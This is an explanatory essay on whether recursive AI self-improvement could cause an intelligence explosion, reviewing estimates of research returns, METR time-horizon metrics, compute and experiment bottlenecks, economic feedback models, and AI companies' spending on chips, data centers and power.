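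Ord is not very worried about the very short loops, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold while the model inside stays the same will probably run out of useful changes soon. AI may shorten the longer loops a great deal, but he expects each to run into some step that simply takes time. That expectation is an engineering judgment rather than a result of the theorem, and it is compatible with a minimum loop time of a day or of three months.

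If there is a minimum length for each pass through the loop, Ord thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Before AI contributes much, capability grows exponentially at a pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over their work, the passes shorten and the growth rate itself rises, making growth super-exponential. Once the passes can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, now at a pace that AI sets, until it nears some ceiling and levels off.

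The machine-speed phase is a steady exponential only if each pass multiplies capability by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but has no measurement to support it. In Li and colleagues' delayed model, the factor keeps rising, so super-exponential growth continues after the passes stop getting shorter. If ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew, the factor would fall and the machine-speed phase might hardly exist.

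Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors famously fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has now passed, and the prediction was wrong. The curve matched the historical data well but began to fail soon after its publication, because the growth rate of the world population peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since. Population growth also could not have met Ord's condition, since people need most of two decades to grow up and have children.

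Ord's curve also flattens eventually, and he lists several possible reasons. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict a chaotic system far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position. The Sun is one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, so the resources within reach are limited. Silicon chips may level off well below what physics allows, and neural networks may level off below what the best possible algorithm could do on the same chips. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, such as skills that people never put into words. Or the first AI systems in the loop may have some weakness that stops progress even earlier.

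Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, and that two explosions might stop at different levels. People who discuss explosions often assume that only those limits would stop one, and then reason about the resulting AI as if it knew everything. Burtsev adds that even strong self-amplification can end, because research within one approach gets harder, and that a major scientific advance may push the limit back. If so, the loop could run away more than once, with slower years in between.

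### Infinite on which scale?

People don't agree on how to measure capability, *A*, and the choice of scale affects what counts as explosive. If a chess program gains 100 points a year on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

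This kind of conversion is less likely to change whether a quantity becomes infinite than whether it grows exponentially. If *A* becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date, so switching between the two can't create or remove a singularity. The problem comes from scales with a maximum, because values on them can't become infinite.

If an AI agent makes fatal mistakes at random and has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of work without one, it has an even chance of finishing a task that takes 6.6 hours. At 99 percent, the task length rises to 69 hours, and at 99.9 percent to 693 hours. At 100 percent, the agent can finish a task of any length, so its score in hours is infinite, even though its reliability has risen by only the last tenth of a percentage point. Ord compares this to the "singularity" that early equations showed at the edge of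 a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress works much like the score in hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) explains that such a scale is used because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent and so can't show whether growth is exponential. But a score with no upper limit can also rise sharply when little has happened. The title of one LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, refers to a rescaled score equal to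 more than 800,000 years of human work.

Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizon could jump from 2 minutes to 30 even if the pace of underlying progress stayed the same.

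An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks tested. Ord notes that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite horizon also would not obviously speed up the research loop, since the horizon measures how long an agent can keep working rather than how quickly it works.

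Some current results fit this worry. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast gains that are getting harder to measure. METR's earlier tests could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful.

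Ord raises the same possibility for computing efficiency, which is the quantity most models of the loop track. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited computing power, AI might solve every such problem and still be mediocre at tasks that can't be scored automatically. An efficiency explosion could then end without producing a system better than people at everything. Choosing which research to pursue is also hard to score, so a lack of good judgment might slow the loop itself.

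### Would a finite explosion still be an event?

Ord's theorem rules out reaching infinity in a finite time under conditions that probably hold, but hardly anyone expected that to happen. Vinge's "month or two (or a day or two)" requires only very fast growth.

Rapid progress need not even be super-exponential. Ord imagines AI research following exactly the path it would have taken with human researchers alone, but ten times as fast, so that each year brings a decade of progress. Solomonoff made the point earlier. He listed what the previous hundred years had brought, including relativity, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons and digital computers, and asked readers to suppose that all of it had arrived in a single year. He was describing a scientific community a hundred times larger than that of 1985, and his example involved no infinity.

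In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably". His mathematics can't settle the question, because later growth in a loop may not follow the pattern people observe early on. Suppose capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite, though someone who knew only the standard growth equation might conclude from the first three months that it would.

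A long minimum time for each pass through the loop prevents infinite growth in a finite time, but it does not guarantee a gradual transition. People see steady progress if each training run takes three months and produces a system slightly better than the last. But if one run produces a system a thousand times better, they see little change for three months and then the whole gain on the day the run ends.

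Whether a finite explosion looks like an event or a period therefore depends on both how long each pass through the loop takes and how much it improves capability. Weekly passes that each add 1 percent would produce growth of 68 percent a year, which is slower than Eth and Davidson think AI software already improves. Three-month passes that each double capability would produce 16-fold growth a year, which is four doublings compared with two in their estimate. If each three-month pass brought a tenfold gain, capability would grow 10,000-fold in a year.

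## Can better software alone keep the loop going?

In the growth equation, progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff at AI companies only if the returns to software research, *r*, were above one. Several groups have tried to estimate *r* from the history of AI.

### Estimates from past progress

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They measure efficiency by comparing how much computing power systems from different years needed to reach the same test score, and they usually measure research effort by counting researchers. If efficiency doubled twice while cumulative research doubled once, *r* was 2.

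Eth and Davidson gathered efficiency measurements from several fields. By 2017, image-recognition programs needed one-eighteenth of the computing power that equally accurate programs had needed in 2012, so their efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. Translation programs doubled in efficiency every four to six months, and programs for the video game Dota every 25 days, though those studies were rougher and covered shorter periods. For language models, the research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a language model of fixed quality halved every 3.6 months, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins caused some of that fall. Eth and Davidson took the rough midpoint of the two language-model figures as their estimate, six months.

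Research effort is just as hard to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, lists growth rates for several ways of counting it, and the choice greatly changes *r*. Epoch's figure for language models works out to 1.4 doublings of efficiency a year. If research effort is measured by OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year, or 1.2 doublings, that figure gives an *r* of about 1.2. If it is measured by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew by only about 23 percent a year, *r* is 4.8. If the computing power that companies use for experiments also counts, research effort grew faster than OpenAI's staff did, and *r* drops to 0.9.

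The sector-wide count makes sense if most advances come from shared ideas, but the company count makes more sense if the leading laboratories now make most of the progress themselves and keep it secret. Tadepalli reports that Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4.

Other researchers have looked at single fields. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models.

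| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. That row probably deserves the most weight, since today's AI researchers are language models. But as the example above shows, any such figure depends heavily on what counts as research effort.

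### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

All of these estimates assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli doubts this, as do Chan and colleagues. He points out that this assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model, from October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If an AI system starts writing better code with the same computing power, the improvement counts as efficiency, because the system could already code.

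The result depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 0, the scarcest task limits overall progress. The higher σ is, the more that extra work on other tasks helps. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which he takes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

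Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and AI labor is free and unlimited. The human staff move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human effort as before. That alone doubles the amount of research. The endless supply of work on the automated tasks also makes up for part of the shortage on the rest, which at a σ of 0.61 roughly triples the total again. Research capacity therefore rises at most about 5.9 times. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task, the second effect is worth a factor of about 37, and the ceiling is about 366. In general, if α (alpha) is the automated share, then

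highest possible research capacity = human staff × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

At a σ of 0 the second effect disappears, and the ceilings are 2 and 10, exactly as in Amdahl's law.

No company has unlimited AI labor, so the next table uses Tadepalli's formulas to calculate research capacity for different amounts of it. Capacity with human staff alone is set to 1.

| AI labor, compared with the human staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
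|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a company gains little from making the AI more efficient. Going from 10 to 1,000 times as much AI labor as human labor raises research capacity by about a third, because people can't do the other half fast enough to keep up. With only 10 times as much, the company gains nothing from automating 99 percent of tasks instead of 90 percent, because its chips would run the same number of AI researchers, spread over more tasks.

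Tadepalli therefore finds two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency must more than double, so that the fixed chips supply enough additional labor, and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks must also more than double. He calls the number of times each one doubles per doubling of research the *efficiency returns* and the *capability returns*. Both must be above one, and the lower of the two determines how progress behaves in the long run.

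Eth and Davidson's argument begins once AI can do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share of the work shrinks fast enough.

### How close is the loop to the threshold?

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He then uses the times that people needed for METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He combines these figures to estimate that doubling cumulative research raises the human ceiling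 about 11-fold. This equals 3.45 doublings, well above the one that the loop needs, though his 95 percent range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60 percent figure comes from just 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30 percent. The capability returns would then be about 1.4 if nothing else changed, so this condition could still hold even if the 60 percent figure were far off.

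The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli averages four measurements of how fast AI becomes more efficient and divides the result by the growth of research staff at the leading companies. The last column below shows the efficiency returns that each measurement would give on its own.

| Measurement | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns |
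|---|---|---|
| Cost of running language models, adjusted for cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training of image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

He gives the first measurement half the weight, because the compute needed to run AI determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. But that measurement covers only open models over a short period, so he uses the other three to check it.

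The bottom row comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that save more computing power in larger training runs. Only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Some of what other studies count as better software may therefore have depended on having more chips, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without more chips. If Tadepalli dropped this row and shared its weight between the other two training measurements, his central estimate would rise from 1.07 to about 1.24.

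Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for six inputs. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too rough for that. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it gave the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

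In the simulations, learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

At the central estimate, the acceleration would hardly look like an explosion. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much cumulative AI research, progress would be about 60 percent faster. With returns of 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's range for the lower of the two estimates, each doubling would more than double the growth rate. The range therefore includes progress that fizzles out, a long period of gentle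 acceleration, and something much more like a single event.

Another objection is that some work is hard to specify as a task. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects that people will be able to hand over any work they understand well enough to specify, but will keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalize. In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research would then stop shrinking at some point, which would rule out an explosion in the long run. But research capacity might still grow a lot before then. If people always had to do 5 percent of the work, capacity could reach at most about 2,200 times that of the human staff at a σ of 0.61, and only 20 times at a σ of 0.

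### Can good ideas make up for scarce experiments?

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments and for training new models, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the loop. He calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

Brilliant researchers might need fewer experiments because they could choose and design them better, or they might have good ideas but no chips to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence in the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the cost of employees relative to computing. If a company buys far more computing per employee when computing becomes relatively cheap,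 computing and employees are probably substitutes.

The estimates point in opposite directions depending on the measure of computing used. With raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and any value above one means that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily. With the number of experiments as large as the company's biggest models, it was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

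The same history can support both answers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that over several years researchers' pay doubles, the price of computing power falls to a tenth, and a company gives each researcher 1,000 times as much computing power. Researchers have become 20 times as expensive relative to computing, and the company has shifted heavily toward computing, so the two look like substitutes. But suppose the company's biggest model also takes 1,000 times as much computing power to train. Each researcher can then run only as many full-size experiments as at the start, and each experiment costs 100 times as much. If the company keeps paying that much for them, it apparently can't do without them.

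If researchers and computing power are substitutes, whether an explosion happens still depends on *r*. Whitfill and Wu calculate that if the two are not substitutes, an explosion on a fixed supply of chips requires new ideas to become easier to find as AI improves. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations of companies and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate based on such experiments "could be badly wrong" as a result. The more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing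 line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

The more useful question is probably how big an experiment has to be. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this speeds up research without removing the bottleneck. For research to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

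Eth and Davidson argue instead that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed level of ability, since those take less compute to train as algorithms improve. But it fails if each test has to match the company's latest model, because the company will usually use its efficiency gains to make that model better, and a full-size test will then take as many chips as ever.

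A shortage of experiments would also affect the estimates of *r*. If Tadepalli had counted the growth of experiment compute as research effort, his estimate of efficiency returns would have been 0.80 instead of 1.07.

### Training each new model from scratch

Even a company with plenty of experiments must train a new model to use its discoveries, and a full-size training run takes months. With a fixed number of chips, the company can shorten the run only by making training more efficient. But it also wants to use those gains to train a better model, and Eth and Davidson note that it can't use the whole gain for both.

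Suppose a training run takes a company three months, and a discovery then makes training four times as efficient. The company could train an equally good model in about three weeks. It could instead train for another three months and get a model that would previously have needed four times as much computing power. Or it could split the gain and, in six and a half weeks, train a model that would previously have needed twice as much.

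If researchers find another fourfold improvement during each run, and the company splits each gain between shorter runs and better models, the runs take 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on, for a total of six months. If the company always trains the best model it can, every run takes three months. Ord's result is that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the passes rapidly shrink toward zero length, so runs of constant length would rule out such a date. Even the company that splits its gains would need researchers to find a fourfold improvement in a few weeks, then in a few days.

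But companies can also improve a model they have already trained. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model's performance in particular areas as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would have. Even if such gains eventually run out, they could keep the loop going between large training runs.

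Retraining is therefore a strong objection to an explosion that takes days or weeks, but a much weaker objection to a slower one. If *r* is only slightly above one and software efficiency takes six months to double, a three-month training run fits within each doubling.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist who predicted the rapid fall in the price of solar power, doubts that the loop is close to sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so, and stronger still to run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

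Smith (2026), the economics blogger who published Naam's article, sums up the case in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short stretches of research. Because of diminishing returns, each increase in capability should speed up research less than the one before, and faster progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

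Smith cites some support from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But contrary to Naam, they also found that AI progress has accelerated.

Rising costs are weaker evidence against an explosion than they may seem. While people do most of the research, companies have to keep adding staff and chips to maintain the pace whether *r* is 0.5 or 2. Telling those cases apart requires comparing how fast costs rise with how fast efficiency improves, and the estimates above disagree about that ratio.

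Naam's figure of five to ten is his judgment about the current feedback loop, in which AI does only part of the research. It would be a much stronger argument if it described a loop in which AI did nearly all of it, because a loop can become much stronger as automation spreads. In the table of research capacity above, raising AI labor from 10 to 100 times the human staff increases capacity by only 27 percent when half of the tasks are automated, but about ninefold when 99 percent are. A loop that is several times too weak today could therefore cross the threshold without any change in how hard ideas are to find. It could also stay too weak for a long time if the last tasks prove hard to automate.

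Naam's account of the loop's strength draws on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists. Two of them, who work at METR, call its numerical estimates "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note on the paper (METR, 2026). They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is central to the loop. They also considered reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running models. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

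Diminishing returns, like explosive growth, can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a model's test score rises by 10 points each time its training compute increases tenfold, so each additional point takes more compute than the last. If each 10-point gain let the model do ten times as much useful research, research output would grow in proportion to compute, and returns measured by that output would not diminish.

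The LessWrong discussion *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* includes a similar objection. People who write AI tests choose the difficulty so that models won't reach the maximum score too soon, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. This equally weakens arguments for diminishing returns and arguments for an explosion when they rest on test scores.

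This problem affects measurements of efficiency less, because a doubling has a definite meaning for the loop. But researchers still have to pick a test and a score at which to measure the gain. According to figures Tadepalli cites, the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Those prices also reflect cheaper chips, business decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. After adjusting for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year for open models, though the estimate varied strongly with the score they chose.

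## What do money, chips and power add to the loop?

Tadepalli's central estimate, which holds the supply of chips fixed, puts the software loop only just above the threshold. Companies actually add chips every month, using the revenue and investment that better AI brings in. This wider loop might keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is slightly too weak to do so alone, although data centers and power plants take much longer to build than software.

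The wider loop starts when a company releases a better model. Customers pay for it, or investors provide money because they expect customers to pay soon, and the company uses the money to order chips and rent space in data centers. Once a new data center has chips and electricity, the company uses part of the center's computing power for research on the next model. AI can also help design better chips, and one day AI-controlled robots might build chip factories.

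### From software to chip factories

Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion differ in how much of this wider loop AI speeds up. The delays below are rough.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What each gain has to wait for | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Tests, and sometimes a new training run | Days to months |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Manufacture of the new chips | Months to about two years |
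| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | New factories, equipment and power plants | Years |

AI could shorten all of these. It might finish a chip design in days, for example, but a factory would still need around three months to make a batch of advanced chips.

New designs also improve only the chips that factories make from then on. Suppose data centers hold three million AI chips and factories make another million a year. If this year's chips are twice as fast as the old ones, total computing power at the end of the year equals that of five million old chips, instead of four million without the new design. Doubling the speed of new chips has therefore added only 25 percent to the total. A software improvement, by contrast, can often increase the output of every chip already installed.

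*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that feedback loops could speed up social change by 10 or even 100 times. Loops outside software might take five to 20 years rather than a few months, but the article argues that they could have dramatic effects even without superintelligence.

### A network of research sectors

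Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the technical and financial parts of the loop in one model. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treats research as a network of sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, faster chips let software researchers run more experiments.

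Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback in this network. Technological feedback passes directly from one research sector to another. Economic feedback passes through the whole economy, as new technology raises output and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh diminishing returns.

The economic feedback has a precedent. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the very long run, economies grew faster when the population was larger. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. This feedback weakened when richer families stopped having more children, but AI could restore it, because a richer company can buy more AI labor if chips are available.

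A simplified version of the model shows where the condition for explosive growth comes from. In this version, AI labor equals software efficiency times the computing power a dollar buys times the number of dollars companies spend. In each sector, AI does a share *f* of the research and people do the rest. Suppose that doubling AI labor raises a sector's total research effort by *f* doublings, or about 41 percent when *f* is 0.5. If research in that sector has returns of *r*, the sector's technology then improves by *r* × *f* doublings.

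Adding up the sectors gives the number of further doublings of AI labor that one doubling eventually causes:

G = (r × f for software) + (r × f for chips) + 1.5 × (r × f for the rest of the economy)

The last term is the economic feedback, which includes a factor of 1.5 because a more productive economy can also afford more machinery. If owners of machines and buildings receive a third of all income, doubling productivity eventually raises output by 1.5 doublings, or about 2.8-fold, and research budgets rise with it.

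When *G* is above one, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, so growth accelerates. If AI does all of the software research and nothing else, the formula reduces to the software-only condition that *r* must exceed one.

The next table sets *r* at 0.8 for software, 4 for chips and 0.3 for the rest of the economy. These figures are invented, but a high value for chips is justified because chip performance has historically doubled far more often than the effort going into chip research.

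| What AI automates | Software | Chips | Rest of the economy | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus 5% of other research | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| The same, plus 20% of other research | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.69 |

Here the software loop dies out on its own, but automating just 5 percent of other research pushes it past the threshold. Nearly all of the gain comes from chips. The economic feedback adds little until AI does a much larger share of the research that raises output elsewhere. A small amount of automation is enough only if software is already close to the threshold. With software returns of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the middle row would total 0.72, which is too low.

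A loop below the threshold still amplifies growth that comes from outside it. If governments or investors keep increasing research budgets for their own reasons, the loop eventually multiplies the resulting growth by 1/(1 − *G*), which is 5 when *G* is 0.8 and 20 when *G* is 0.95. The economy could therefore grow very fast for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

### A singularity within six years

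Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity, in the strict mathematical sense, within six years.

Full automation of software research is by far the more demanding assumption. AI companies have not achieved it, so the six years have not begun.

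Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. The simplified formula assumes that more AI labor on some tasks can largely make up for scarce human labor on others. With half the tasks automated, ten times as much AI labor would raise research effort 3.2-fold. In Tadepalli's model, where tasks substitute less well for one another, the gain soon becomes far smaller. *G* would then fall as AI labor grew, and the explosion would die out.

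Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. In Tadepalli's figures, for example, if AI labor rises from 10 to 100 times the human staff while the automated share of tasks goes from 50 to 90 percent, research capacity grows about 16-fold, more than the tenfold growth in AI labor. The result therefore depends on how fast automation spreads, which may vary a lot between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones behind the growth equation), finds that how much AI can speed up a field depends largely on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Software and chip manufacturing could easily differ on all three.

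The simplest curve that becomes infinite after six years is six divided by the number of years left. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after three years and 6 after five, and then shoots up in the final weeks. If progress followed this curve to the last day, people living through it would see it speed up for several years and then see something very much like an event.

But the final weeks are the least believable part. Ord's objection to models without delays is especially serious for a loop that runs through factories and power plants. If the loop stays above the threshold only because of new chips, and new chips take a year to arrive, it can't keep speeding up from week to week. On the curve above, this delay would start to limit the loop around the fifth year, when the quantity had grown only sixfold. Progress could stay fast from there, but it would look more like an extended period than a single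 event. A software loop that is above the threshold by itself could still keep speeding up, since it wouldn't have to wait for hardware.

Other economists think the main source of explosive growth lies outside research. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of what would happen if AI could do essentially all work, conclude that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Korinek is also one of the four economists behind the NBER model. Suppose $1 million worth of machines produces $300,000 of goods a year after repairs, and the owners reinvest two-thirds of this in more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 20 percent a year. Today such growth soon slows because new machines need workers to run them. If machines needed no workers, the stock could keep growing at 20 percent a year without any new inventions.

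### What companies are spending

Investment, the financial part of the loop, is already growing fast. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Most of this goes into data centers and their equipment. In January the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. By October the plan had risen to $720 to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald thought a trillion dollars in 2027 was likely.

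Spending that grows by 84 percent a year doubles about every 14 months. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, so even this record investment grows more slowly than the software improves.

The companies are also running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left over after investment, fell to $62 billion over the last four quarters, from $209 billion a year earlier. Raising annual investment from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would take another $270 billion a year. Some of that can come from growing profits, but the rest would have to come from lenders, shareholders or cuts elsewhere.

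Better software can help pay for the loop. Meta told investors that its Muse AI was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A company that spends $2 on computing for every $1 of revenue loses $1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it spends 20 cents and makes a profit of 80 cents. But competitors with similar gains may force it to cut its prices, so that customers get much of the benefit and the company has less to invest in the next round.

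### What money can't buy quickly

Money can take time to turn into computing power. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Companies deal with these delays by reserving capacity years ahead. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Wall Street Journal* analysis, describes about $3 trillion of future commitments, mostly related to AI, that nine large technology companies had left off their balance sheets. About $1.2 trillion was for leases that had not yet begun, roughly four times the amount a year earlier. Meta, for instance, will start renting a giant data center in Louisiana in 2029. Another $1.9 trillion was for chips and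 other purchases.

These contracts make the wider loop slow to react in either direction. If AI research suddenly sped up in 2027, companies would mostly have to work with the data centers they had already ordered, and if progress disappointed them, they would still have to pay. The purchase commitments of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion three months later, an increase of more than twice what it invested that quarter.

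Data center developers also have to plan for electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that would supply data centers without relying on utilities, enough to power 65 percent of American homes. Power companies are building another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants for the grid, in large part because of data centers. Developers may never build some of the planned plants, so the total is better evidence of how much power they expect to need than of how much they will get.

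AI companies have begun to buy power equipment themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic took over another firm's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). At that price of $2 billion per gigawatt, generators for all 177 planned gigawatts would cost about $354 billion, half of what the four largest spenders are investing this year. The cost of generators therefore seems unlikely to stop the loop. Anthropic's decision to buy existing orders suggests that getting the equipment soon was worth paying for.

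Local opposition can cause delays that money does little to shorten. Developers had to delay or stop 45 American data center projects worth nearly $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch in EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved*. The four companies invested about $170 billion in the same quarter. The figures are not directly comparable, since a project's cost is spread over several years, but the delayed projects are large enough to matter.

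### The fall in AI shares

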